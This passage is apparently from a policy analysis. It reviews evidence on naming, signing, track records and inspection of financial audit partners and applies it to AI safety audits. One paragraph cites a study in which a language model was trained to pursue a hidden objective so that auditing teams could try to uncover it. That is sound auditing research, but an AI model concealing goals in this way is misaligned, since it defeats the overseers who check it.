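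Even if the rule caused the whole British improvement, the effect of signing cannot be separated from the effect of disclosure, because shareholders learned partners' names at the same time as partners began to sign. Britain also already had licensed auditors, detailed standards and inspectors who could read the files, so a partner who signed in 2010 knew that someone might later compare the work with an agreed standard. The first lead auditors in Illinois will sign without any of this, so the British result probably overstates what their signatures would achieve alone.

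## The United States rule that audit partners be named

Since 31 January 2017, American audit firms have had to file a public form, Form AP, naming the partner who led each audit of a listed company. The partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name only. Any effect of the American rule therefore comes from publicity alone, whereas the British and Dutch rules also required partners to sign in their own names. Studies that compared audits under the rule with similar audits outside it found little change in quality.

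### From a signature to a form

The PCAOB first considered requiring the engagement partner to sign the audit report. Its advisory group discussed the idea in 2005, 2007 and 2008, according to PCAOB board member Daniel Goelzer's *Statement on Concept Release on Requiring the Engagement Partner to Sign*. A committee advising the US Treasury also recommended a signature in October 2008.

In July 2009 the board asked the public for comments. It suggested that "the act of signing itself" could make partners feel more accountable, much as chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. Another board member, Charles Niemeier, asked in a PCAOB statement of the same title, "what problem would such a requirement solve?" *What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright, 2019) describes the 23 letters the board received.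 The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, supported requiring a signature. The big accounting firms opposed it, arguing in part, as British auditors had, that partners were already careful and that an audit is a team effort.

The PCAOB's *Docket 029*, the public file on the rule, shows how the board scaled back its proposal. In October 2011 the board dropped the idea of having partners sign the audit report and proposed printing their names in it instead. One member, Steven Harris, still wanted signatures. Corporate Law and Governance's *USA* (2011) quotes him: "nothing focuses the mind quite like putting one's individual signature on a document". The board kept the printed name in a revised proposal of December 2013, but in June 2015 it asked about moving the name to a separate form. It adopted that version, Rule 3211, in December 2015. Doty, the board's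 chairman, said in *Statement on Adoption of Rules to Require Disclosure of Engagement Partner* (2015) that the rule would bring American audits into line with international practice "in our own way". Cahill's *SEC Approves Audit Transparency Rules* (2016) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the board's rules, approved this one on 9 May 2016.

### Why the name went into a separate filing

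The main reason was the risk of lawsuits. When an American company sells new shares or bonds to the public, it files a registration statement that contains or refers to its audited accounts. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an expert named as having certified part of that document must consent in writing. If that part turns out to be materially misleading, investors can sue the expert without proving intent to deceive, and the expert must show that they investigated with reasonable care.

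Audit firms already accept this liability, but they feared that a partner named in the audit report would count as a separate expert and become personally liable too. A named partner would also have to consent, and the firms worried that one who had retired or left on bad terms might hold up a share sale. Posner reports that one of the four largest firms was willing to support naming if the SEC dealt with the liability problem. It also suggested naming the firm's leaders, so that readers would not mistake the audit for one person's work.

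Some firms argued that the threat of lawsuits would make audits worse. PwC warned in 2009 that partners who feared personal liability might be less willing to make the judgements an audit requires, which could raise costs without improving quality.

British law deals with the problem by stating that a partner who signs takes on no extra civil liability. The PCAOB could not amend the Securities Act, so it moved the name out of the audit report. Lawmakers writing rules for AI audits have more freedom, because a statute can both require a signature and specify what liability comes with it.

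Investors regarded the form as an acceptable second best, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). The accounting firms mostly accepted it, though KPMG told the board that it still did not expect the form to make partners more accountable. That expectation may have been correct, because a disclosure that exposes partners to less risk also gives them less reason to change how they work.

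### What Form AP records

A firm must file Form AP within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing, or within 10 days if the filing is a registration statement. The form gives the partner's full name, the office that issued the report, and any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the work. Anyone can search the forms on the PCAOB's website.

Each partner also has a ten-digit number. A partner who changes firms gets a new number, but the new firm must also list the old ones so that a bad record does not disappear. The board's staff had found that shared names, changed names and moves between firms affected less than 0.5% of partners at the four largest firms, but adding the numbers cost little.

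Form AP requires a signature, but not necessarily the engagement partner's. Any authorised partner or officer can sign by typing their name, which certifies that the form is accurate but certifies nothing about the audit itself.

Some commenters asked the PCAOB to include each partner's industry experience, disciplinary history and past restatements on the form. The board declined, citing the cost and time needed to start the system. Some commenters expected outside companies to supply such information instead. In November 2024 the board adopted a plan to add figures such as the workload and experience of each audit's senior staff, but withdrew it in February 2025, before the SEC had approved it.

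Form AP still appears to be in force in late 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. The board's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC appointed a new chair and several new members in early 2026.

### The first year under the rule

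Cunningham and colleagues studied American companies whose auditors signed their reports between 31 January and 29 June 2017. They excluded later reports because, from 30 June, audit firms also had to disclose the other accounting firms involved in an audit, which could have had its own effect on audits. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure.

They could not use restatements because companies took an average of 786 days from the start of a misstated period to announce the correction. Instead, they used abnormal accruals and two less familiar measures. One is a score for how closely a company's accounts resemble those of companies known to have misstated theirs. The other counts an auditor's opinion on a client's internal controls as questionable if it disagrees with a statistical model's prediction. This measure is crude because the model lacks information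 the auditor gained by examining the company.

Abnormal accruals and misstatement scores fell from the year before, while fees and the share of questionable opinions rose. To test whether the rule caused these changes, the researchers compared these companies with three other groups.

Some companies had already revealed their partner's name by introducing the partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posting a recording or transcript. The researchers found 167 companies in the S&P 1500 stock index that did this in 2016. If publicity improves audits, the rule should have had more effect at companies that had not already named their partner. This assumes that a mention in a recording exposes a partner about as much as a searchable database does. If it exposes them less, Form AP would have affected both groups, and the comparison would understate its effect.

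Other companies received their audit reports between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule took effect. Using them as a comparison group assumes that companies with different financial year-ends would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also assumes that partners did not become more careful in advance, although they had known about the rule since December 2015.

British companies were the third group. Their audit partners had signed audit reports since 2009, so the naming rules did not change for them in 2017. But the British vote to leave the EU in June 2016 and the sharp fall in the pound afterwards could have affected their accounts. Abnormal accruals in Britain and the United States were also moving differently before the American rule, so the researchers had to use another version of that measure.

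In the table, "n.s." marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Estimated effect of the rule | Abnormal accruals, % of assets | Misstatement score | Questionable opinions on controls | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after only | −0.5 | −0.045 | +1.5 points | +3.9% |
| Compared with companies that had already named the partner | −0.3 (n.s.) | +0.009 (n.s.) | +1.7 points (n.s.) | +4.7% |
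| Compared with companies that reported just before the rule | 0.0 (n.s.) | +0.017 (n.s.) | −1.9 points (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |
| Compared with British companies | n.s. | n.s. | Not measured | n.s. (audit and other fees combined) |

The apparent improvements in quality disappear in every comparison. Fees rose relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other two groups. The increase is weak evidence that naming made audits more expensive, because it is partly due to a fall of about 1% in fees at those companies, which the study does not explain.

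Like the Dutch study, this one could have missed a modest effect. The rule could plausibly have lowered abnormal accruals by as much as 1.9% of assets, or raised them by as much as 1.4%, relative to companies that had already named their partners. That range excludes a reduction as large as the 4.1% that Carcello and Li estimated for Britain. But a reduction of 1.9% of assets would still be worthwhile, since abnormal accruals averaged about 10% of assets in the full sample. The comparison with companies that reported just before the rule is somewhat more precise, with a plausible range of about 1.4% in either direction.

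Cunningham and colleagues tested six other measures, including whether companies narrowly met analysts' forecasts and whether they wrote down assets. Only one improved. After the rule, bad news reached reported profits faster relative to good news than it did at the American comparison companies. If all nine measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 37%. The improvement appeared in two comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two share many companies.

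Naming partners may have helped where audits were riskier. Abnormal accruals fell more at companies with weak internal controls and at those more likely to face lawsuits, where an auditor's mistake is probably more likely to be discovered. But the researchers ran dozens of tests on different kinds of companies and auditors, so a few positive results could have arisen by chance.

### Why other studies found more change

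Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees were significantly higher in the rule's first year than in the year before, and that auditors finished their reports sooner. Cunningham and colleagues found much the same when they made that comparison, so the two studies disagree mainly about what caused the changes.

Abnormal accruals fell by about 0.5% of assets both at companies under the rule and at companies whose reports came just too early for it. In a before-and-after study, the whole reduction looks like an effect of the rule, but the similar fall at the other companies suggests that it would have happened anyway. Likewise, fees rose by 3.9% at companies under the rule and by 4.8% at those whose reports came just too early.

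A longer study without a comparison group has the same weakness. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021), in the *Journal of Risk and Financial Management*, covers up to three years before and after the rule. Audit fees were about 4% higher in the first year under the rule than in the year before, and about 8% higher in the three years after the rule than in the three years before. American consumer prices rose by about 6% between the middle years of those two periods, so inflation could explain much of the longer-term increase.

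The same study found more restatements in the first year, which the researchers interpret as a sign that auditors had become more independent and so reported more errors. This is possible, but fewer restatements could also have counted as an improvement, because auditors might have prevented the errors, so the increase is weak evidence that the rule worked. When the researchers compared American companies with British ones, they found no significant difference in abnormal accruals or total fees over either period. They still concluded that the rule was likely to have improved audits, which is more than the comparison supports. They also found no significant change in how quickly bad news reached profits, the one measure that improved in Cunningham and colleagues' study.

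*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a study in the *Journal of Risk and Financial Management*, associates naming audit partners with lower abnormal accruals and with auditors detecting more weaknesses in internal controls. But its data come from 2013 to 2016, when disclosure was still voluntary. Companies whose accounts were already good may have been more willing to name their audit partners, which would explain the association even if naming did not improve audits.

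There is also some evidence that named auditors became too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. But the *Journal of Risk and Financial Management* study cites research by Abbott and colleagues (2021) that found fewer warnings after the rule. The 2022 paper and the Abbott research may even be versions of the same study. Neither result is strong evidence until someone explains why they conflict.

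### Whether investors use the names

In *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) examined whether trading increased, share prices moved, or the gap between buying and selling prices changed after firms disclosed their partners' names. They found little evidence of a significant response.

This is unsurprising, since an investor learns almost nothing from an unfamiliar name. The name becomes useful once the investor knows something about the partner's other work. A supporter of the rule, quoted by the American Accounting Association, described it as a way to look at "behavior and accountability over time".

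Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson tested this by looking at how the shares of a partner's other clients performed when one client announced a restatement. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that, around the announcement, those shares performed 0.86 percentage points worse than the shares of other companies affected by the restatement. For a client worth $2 billion, that is a loss of about $17 million. The reaction was stronger after severe restatements and among smaller, riskier and less profitable clients.

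The experiment by Lambert and colleagues similarly found that people avoided a company that shared a named partner with one that had restated its financial statements, but this result is more persuasive because real investors had money at stake. Investors might still have been reacting to something else the clients had in common, such as the same local audit office, although the researchers tried to exclude the known ways one company's restatement affects others. Aobdia has worked for the PCAOB and advises it, so he is not entirely detached from the debate.

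If this finding is right, a partner's failure now costs the partner's other clients money, which gives their boards a reason to be careful about which partners they accept. But the finding does not show that partners do better work as a result. It also depends on restatements, which are public and easy to connect to a particular audit, whereas a careless AI audit may never be discovered.

### A number, a form or a printed name

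Before the board adopted the rule, the Council of Institutional Investors warned that a separate form might make partners feel less accountable than a signature or a name in the audit report would. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested this as one possible reason they found no general improvement in audit quality.

Canada has tried several formats. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, studied three rules introduced over about ten years:

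- From December 2008, audit reports by accountants in Quebec had to include the engagement partner's permit number.
- From 2017, auditors of Canadian companies also listed in the United States had to file Form AP.
- A later rule required the partner's name in the audit reports of listed companies that were not also listed in the United States.

Each rule covered only some Canadian companies, so the researchers could compare those companies with others in the same country under otherwise similar regulation. This avoids many of the problems of comparing Britain with France or the United States. The researchers tested the short-term effect of each format and the long-term effect of permit numbers on eight measures of audit quality, including later restatements. Three of the 32 results were statistically significant, all positive. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the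 5% level, or about three at the 10% level, so this is little evidence of a benefit.

The Canadian study makes it less likely that printing the partner's name in the report would have improved American audits. It also gives little support to the idea that naming needs several years to work, although its long-term test covered only permit numbers, which are less informative to most readers than names. But none of the three Canadian formats was a personal signature. In the laboratory market run by Blay, Gooden and colleagues, signing reduced misreporting further than publicity alone did. No country has added signatures to already public names in a way that would test whether this also happens in real audits.

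### The people who already knew

A simpler explanation for the American results is that the people with the most power over a partner already knew who the partner was. The firm had appointed the partner and monitored the partner's work. At large companies, the audit committee often interviews several candidates for the role. PCAOB inspectors also had the names, and used partners' past performance to help choose which audits to examine. A retired Deloitte partner told the PCAOB that shareholders at annual meetings "not only had my name but could see my face".

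Form AP added only outsiders to this list, and they have less influence over a partner's career. If partners already had strong reasons to be careful, as the firms had argued, the extra publicity may have made little difference. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as another possible explanation for their results, but they cannot separate it from the effect of the format with their data.

The Canadian results are some evidence against the idea that strict American regulation left little for naming to improve. Bédard and colleagues describe Canadian regulation as less strict, so naming should have had more room to help there, but they found no widespread improvement. However, Canadian firms and audit committees also knew who their partners were, so the difference between the two countries may have been too small to matter.

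Naming auditors has more room to improve AI audits than financial audits because nobody inspects AI auditors, but this also means there is no inspector to use the names. Telling a regulator who led each audit might help much more than telling the public, if the regulator could examine that person's other work. The American studies could not have detected this benefit because PCAOB inspectors already had the names.

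## How much individual auditors differ and whether a track record can show it

When one client of an American audit partner restated its accounts, investors lowered their valuations of the partner's other clients. This makes sense only if partners differ in quality despite their firms' manuals and reviews, and if one mistake by a partner predicts others. Research from several countries suggests that partners differ. AI auditors probably differ too, but each will lead so few audits that the results could rarely show who is good.

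### Auditors who repeat their mistakes

In China, a senior auditor who decides the main questions and a more junior one who does the fieldwork usually both sign each audit report. Huang's *The Effect of Individual Auditors on Audit Quality* describes how Gul, Wu and Yang (2013) used these signatures to follow 878 auditors through 14,802 sets of annual accounts from 1998 to 2009. Including the auditors' identities made the researchers' statistical models 7% to 34% better at explaining audit quality, depending on the measure. Reported profit could differ by as much as 2.6% of assets between clients of a conservative auditor and clients of an aggressive one.

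*The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors* (Li et al., 2017) found that Chinese auditors who had performed a failed audit also did worse work for their other clients, both in the same year and in other years. It found little sign of this among colleagues who had not failed, which suggests that the problem lay with the person more than the firm. *The Informativeness of Audit Partner Reputation* similarly found that in Taiwan, when one of a partner's clients restated its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to restate theirs the following year.

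The Swedish study by Knechel and colleagues comes closest to testing a track record. Auditors must warn readers if a client may not survive the coming year, and a year later the outcome is known. The researchers counted the mistakes that partners at the four largest firms made in their first two years in the data, then checked whether the same partners made the same mistakes later. Partners gave no warning for 77% of the clients that went bankrupt within a year, and gave false alarms for 4% of those that survived.

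In a post for LSE Business Review, the researchers reported that partners who had often missed failing clients had a "three to four times greater chance" of doing so again. They presumably meant odds, since a 77% probability cannot triple. If a partner with a good record would miss half of all failures, a partner with a bad record, whose odds of missing one are 3.5 times as high, would miss 78%.

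Partners with a history of false alarms gave more false alarms later, but they also missed fewer bankruptcies. Their records therefore seem to reflect how readily they give warnings more than how well they can tell a failing company from a healthy one.

Outsiders seem to hold only missed failures against a partner. The Swedish researchers found that a partner's record of missed failures raised the estimated chance of a client's insolvency by a percentage point, compared with an average of 1.9%, while a record of false alarms made no difference to lenders. *The Effect of Audit Report Failures on Audit Partner Reputation* (Chang, Choy and Duh, 2020) likewise found that partners lost other clients after missing a failure but not after a false alarm. If the public judged AI auditors this way, a published record would encourage the excessive warnings that some models of naming predict.

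*Capital market consequences of audit partner quality* (Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi, 2015) found that share prices in Taiwan responded more strongly to profit announcements when the company had a higher-quality audit partner. Prices also rose when a company replaced a lower-quality partner with a higher-quality one. This shows that investors believed partners differed in quality, but it is weaker evidence of an actual difference than repeated mistakes by the same partners.

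### Partners do not get their clients at random

A partner's results depend partly on their clients. Suppose two equally skilled partners each miss 10% of serious errors. If 30% of one partner's clients have such an error, compared with 10% of the other's, the first partner will miss an error in 3% of audits and the second in 1%. The first looks three times worse despite being just as good. Audit firms may also give their hardest clients to their best partners, in which case judging partners by a simple count of failures would penalize the best ones.

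*Archival research on audit partners* (Hardies, Hossain and Chapple, 2021) built on criticisms in a 2018 review by Clive Lennox and Xi Wu. It examined 42 studies of whether partners' characteristics, such as experience or gender, affect audit quality. Of these, 24 did not specifically address how partners and clients are matched, and only three used restatements as a measure. The findings were mixed for most characteristics. For instance, more experienced partners charged higher fees in France and the United States but lower fees in Belgium.

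Hardies and colleagues recommend studying companies that change their audit partner but keep their audit firm. The client stays the same, so a change in its accounts is more likely to come from the partner. Only two of the 42 studies had done this. The method is imperfect, because a firm that knows a partner must step down can choose a successor who suits the client.

*Audit partner style and financial statement comparability* (Frost, He and colleagues, 2024) used the names on Form AP to run a test of this kind in the United States. It found that two companies with different partners had more similar accounts after both moved to the same partner. Across the whole sample, sharing a partner at one of the four largest firms reduced the average difference in abnormal accruals between two companies by 12.6%, while sharing only a local office reduced it by 4.4%.

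This is good evidence that American partners have a personal style, even under strict regulation. But similar accounts are not necessarily accurate, since a partner who lets every client exaggerate its profits by the same amount would also make the clients' accounts more alike. Frost and colleagues found no such similarity among clients of partners at smaller audit firms, so it is unclear whether to expect a personal style from auditors at the small organisations that do most of the in-depth work on AI.

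Individual auditors probably matter, but it is uncertain how much. Repeated failures by the same auditor could partly reflect bad clients, but that explanation fits less well with the American companies whose accounts changed after a change of auditor. AI auditing has fewer settled procedures than financial auditing, which leaves more to the lead auditor's judgement.

### What changes when an inspector changes workplace

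Any difference between auditors may come partly from their employers. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, examined this using more than three million vehicle emissions tests from a northern US state. The inspectors worked at garages, which had a reason to be lenient because drivers tend to return to a garage that passes their car. A dishonest inspector could pass even the dirtiest car by testing a cleaner one in its place.

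The state recorded which inspector did each test, so Pierce and Snyder could follow 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage in 2003 and 2004. They estimated each garage's leniency from tests other inspectors did there, allowing for the cars' age, mileage and model. Then they checked whether an inspector passed more cars while working at a more lenient garage.

When inspectors changed garages, their pass rates shifted almost at once by about a fifth of the difference between the old garage's rate and the new one's. If the new garage's pass rate was 10 percentage points higher, the inspector's own rate rose by about two points. Pierce and Snyder concluded that the inspectors were probably responding to pressure or incentives at work rather than changing their beliefs about right and wrong.

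The estimate could be too high because inspectors chose where to work, and an inspector who had already decided to be more lenient might have looked for a lenient garage. It could also be too low. A typical garage had fewer than two inspectors working on a given day, so the researchers often had to judge its leniency from very few people, and errors in that measure would make the workplace seem less influential than it was. At garages that did more than 1,000 tests over the two years, inspectors moved about 40% of the way. Inspectors who had personally done more than 1,000 tests moved only about 10%.

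A lead auditor's record would partly reflect the employer's influence. Someone who was strict at an independent non-profit might become more lenient at a firm that hopes to sell the developer other services. A public register should therefore record the auditor's employer at the time of each audit, as Form AP does for financial audits, so that readers can compare the auditor's work under different employers.

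### Training, experience and other traits

Until auditors have track records, a developer or regulator has to judge them by their qualifications. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied which auditors report more problems, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. As in the Illinois compliance audit, an outsider checks a company against a written code of conduct. These factory audits can also fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

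Teams with less experience or less training recorded fewer violations. Managers of factory auditors told the researchers that experience teaches people tricks, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day. Earlier research on government inspectors had suggested the opposite, that new inspectors report everything because they cannot tell which violations are serious. All-male teams also recorded fewer violations than teams that included women. The study found that repeat visits by the same auditor and who paid for the audit also influenced the results, but these have more to do with the rules for hiring auditors than with auditors' traits.

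A count of violations has the same weakness as a count of warnings, since a longer list may include trivial points. The result on training is still useful because lawmakers can require training before the first audit. Hardies and colleagues also found some evidence that expertise matters. In their Australian data, companies paid higher audit fees when a partner who specialized in their industry replaced one who did not, and results for other measures were largely similar.

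Formal credentials are a less reliable guide. Gul and colleagues found that Chinese auditors with graduate degrees were more aggressive, while those who had worked at large international firms did better audits. Members of the Chinese Communist Party did worse audits. Wu suggested that their political connections may have protected them from penalties. Party membership would not help in choosing an American auditor, but the finding is a hint that auditors respond to the risk of punishment.

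### Whether employers reward accuracy

An audit firm knows far more about its staff than the public does. If firms promoted the most accurate auditors and removed the worst, a public record would add little. Some evidence suggests they do. Aobdia and Petacchi found that American firms replaced partners after restatements, and a study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz supports this finding. It found that low-quality audits led firms to replace engagement partners early, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *2017–18 Year in Review*.

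But firms also want to keep their clients. Darren Kisgen and colleagues examined this conflict in a 2020 study of analysts at Moody's, a credit-rating agency. Moody's rates how likely companies are to repay their debts, and those companies pay for the ratings, much as AI developers pay their auditors. Moody's was more likely to promote analysts whose ratings proved accurate, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted.

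Similarly, an AI audit firm would not want a lead auditor who misses dangerous flaws, but it might prefer one who finds them without annoying the developer. In some markets, leniency may even help an auditor's career. Pierce and Snyder argue in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover* that customers' demand for fraudulent emissions tests helps dishonest inspectors keep their jobs longer. A public record could help a strict auditor whose employer undervalues strictness, if someone else wants to hire one.

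### Why outcomes would take decades to show who is good

Suppose one lead auditor misses 10% of serious flaws and another misses 20%. To make the comparison as easy as possible, suppose also that every developer has exactly one serious flaw and that the public eventually learns whether the auditor found it. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two auditors who are equally good. The number of audits needed from each auditor is roughly

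$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false result, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the answer is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 audits each. Smaller differences take far longer to detect:

| Miss rates | Audits needed from each auditor | Years at two audits a year |
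|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | About 680 | 340 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 100 |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 | 30 |
| 10% and 50% | About 20 | 10 |

If six developers each had two audits a year, there would be 12 audits a year across the whole field. Even if the two auditors split all of them, they would need about 33 years to do 200 each. By then, AI systems would have changed so much that the auditors' early results would be weak evidence of their current skill.

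Comparing auditors is harder in practice. If only one developer in five has a serious flaw, each auditor needs about 1,000 audits to encounter 200 flaws. If most missed flaws are also never discovered, the number rises to several thousand. Developers differ too, so some of the apparent difference between two auditors would be due to their clients.

Financial researchers get around this by pooling data on many auditors. The Swedish study included 922 bankruptcies, and its partners had about 53 clients each on average, although Hardies and colleagues point out that this figure gives too much weight to the busiest partners. Even with that much data, the study showed only that partners with bad records do worse on average, not that any particular partner is bad. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aobdia and colleagues argue that studies of a disclosure rule's first years miss much of its value, because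 the benefits grow as information accumulates. This is plausible for American audit partners, but information about AI auditors would accumulate too slowly to help much.

People do not always need statistical proof to act on a track record. Suppose a developer's board thinks a lead auditor is equally likely to be the kind who misses 10% of flaws or the kind who misses 20%. One known miss raises the chance that this is the worse kind from 50% to 67%. That may be enough reason to choose someone else, but it would be a poor reason to end a career, since there is still a one in three chance that the auditor is the better kind. Successes are less informative than misses. Finding the flaw in five audits out of five would raise the chance that this is the better kind from 50% to only 64%.

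### Grades, repeated tests and planted flaws

Because outcomes are so scarce, a useful record would need to include other evidence of how well an auditor works, such as inspection results. An inspector could read the files and grade 20 decisions from each audit, for example by checking whether the auditor had enough evidence to conclude that a safeguard worked. Ten audits would then yield 200 grades. These would be less informative than 200 grades from separate audits, because an auditor who is rushed or badly informed on one audit is likely to make several poor decisions in it. If the correlation between grades from the same audit were 0.2, each audit would provide only about as much information as four independent grades, and it would take 48 audits to tell a 10% rate of bad decisions from a 20% rate.

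That is a quarter of the number needed when judging by outcomes, but an auditor doing two audits a year would still take 24 years to reach it. Inspection grades could identify a very bad auditor much sooner. They would be less useful for ranking competent auditors, especially if inspectors disagreed about what counts as a bad decision.

A regulator could also have many auditors, for example 20 lead auditors, read the same confidential case files, adapted from past audits, and decide whether the developer had complied with its framework. Because everyone would judge the same cases, nobody could do better by having easier clients. An auditor who judged 40 short cases a year would have a record of 200 after five years. The difficulty is deciding which answers are right. If 18 auditors approve a developer's safeguards and two object, the two may be careless, or they may be the only ones who noticed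 a real problem.

Planting flaws solves that difficulty, because whoever plants them knows the answer. The BMJ did this when it sent reviewers a paper with deliberate errors. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with a language model. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data than the others, so its failure was not a fair measure of its members' skill. Any score for an individual auditor would need to allow for such differences in access.

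For a compliance audit, a developer could insert a falsified test log or a record of a release that nobody had approved. Planting ten flaws in each audit would produce evidence much faster than waiting for real ones to surface. But the planted flaws would have to resemble real failures, which are often subtler than a forged document, and auditors might spend their time looking for plants. Someone outside the developer's safety team would need to choose the flaws, because a developer could tell a friendly auditor where they were.

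Tests like these mostly measure whether an auditor can find a problem. They show less about whether the auditor would report it to a client who might not renew the contract, because clients don't resent an auditor for finding a flaw planted as a test. A regulator could make the test more realistic by arranging the flaws with the developer's board and keeping them secret from the managers who deal with the auditor. Those managers would then dispute the finding as if it were real, until the board told them the flaw was planted.

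## Inspection, penalties and personal liability

A single inspection can reveal that an AI audit was careless, even though inspection grades might take decades to show which of two competent auditors is better. A regulator can then penalise the person who led the audit without waiting for an accident. Financial regulators already do this, and the evidence that inspections improve audits is stronger than the evidence that naming auditors does.

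### From a careless audit to a penalty

Inspectors need a written record of the audit. PCAOB standards require the audit team to document its work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

In the UK, the FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2016) describes how inspectors assess the work of the second partner, who reviews the team's main judgements. The inspectors look for review notes, comments on drafts, records of discussions with the team and the hours the reviewer spent. One firm kept neither the reviewers' questions nor their comments, so inspectors could not tell how rigorously the reviewers had challenged the team. In a tenth of audits, inspectors found weaknesses that the reviewer had missed. An inspector of an Illinois AI audit could have even less to examine, because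 the act does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report.

PCAOB inspectors usually read only the riskier parts of an audit file. If they conclude that the audit team lacked enough evidence for its opinion, the firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report before the board and another 30 to ask the SEC to review the final version, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Auditors often complain that inspectors penalise reasonable differences of judgement. The PCAOB replies that it reports only failures to gather enough evidence.

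An inspection finding is a criticism of the firm. To punish a partner, the PCAOB must open a separate case and show that the partner personally broke a rule or standard. The law allows modest fines for a single negligent violation, but the board can suspend or bar someone only for intentional or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board reorganised the staff who bring these cases in November 2026.

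In December 2007 the PCAOB barred James Fazio, a former Deloitte partner, but allowed him to apply to return after two years. He had led the 2003 audit of Ligand Pharmaceuticals, which recorded sales when it shipped drugs to wholesalers, although the wholesalers could send them back. The board found that he had not properly examined whether Ligand could estimate those returns. Ligand later cut its reported 2003 product sales by about half. The board also fined Deloitte $1 million because some of its managers had known enough about Fazio's weaknesses to see the risk of leaving him in charge. Fazio and Deloitte settled without admitting or denying the findings.

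The FRC's best-known case concerns Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in January 2018. In October 2023 the FRC fined KPMG, Carillion's auditor, £21 million. It also fined Peter Meehan, the KPMG partner who had led the audits, £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years, after finding that he had accepted management's figures without enough evidence or scepticism.

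A tribunal had already punished Meehan in 2022 because members of his team had given FRC inspectors false documents about the 2016 audit. It also excluded three managers for seven or eight years, and reprimanded the most junior person accused without imposing a fine. Inspection can put junior staff in a difficult position, since they often prepare the documents and depend on the partner for promotion. A record of who made each decision would help protect them from being blamed for a partner's choices.

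These cases were slow. Fazio's penalty came almost four years after the audit, and Meehan's 2023 penalty came more than six years after he signed his last report on Carillion. An AI developer would probably have replaced the audited models several times by then, so a regulator of AI auditors might need a quick way to suspend an auditor while it investigates.

### Why inspection can work when accidents are rare

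In the earlier example, a named auditor skipped an extra week of testing that cost $5,000, because a missed flaw was too unlikely to be discovered. An inspector can notice missing work even if there was no flaw to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspector reads one file in five and has a 50% chance of noticing the missing week. If the auditor would then lose $100,000 in fines and earnings, skipping the week has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $10,000. This is more than the $5,000 saved, so the auditor does the work, even though the penalty is only a twentieth of the $2 million reputational loss in the earlier example.

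Inspection gives auditors a reason to do whatever inspectors check, which may not be what matters most. For example, auditors will produce more documents if inspectors count them. An inspector of AI audits would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a test could have revealed a given flaw, and people with that knowledge are also the most in demand as auditors.

### Evidence that inspection improves audits

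The effect of inspection in the United States is hard to measure because every auditor of a listed company is subject to it, and it began alongside other reforms. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, avoided this problem by studying foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some foreign governments refused to allow it.

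The PCAOB could inspect auditors in some countries, while other governments blocked its inspectors. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had no observable differences before inspections began, and the later difference appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Governments that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways that changed over time, but this comparison is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after one.

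Inspection may also improve audits that the inspectors never see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries. These companies were not listed in the United States, but their auditors had other clients that were. Audits of the companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in announced profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

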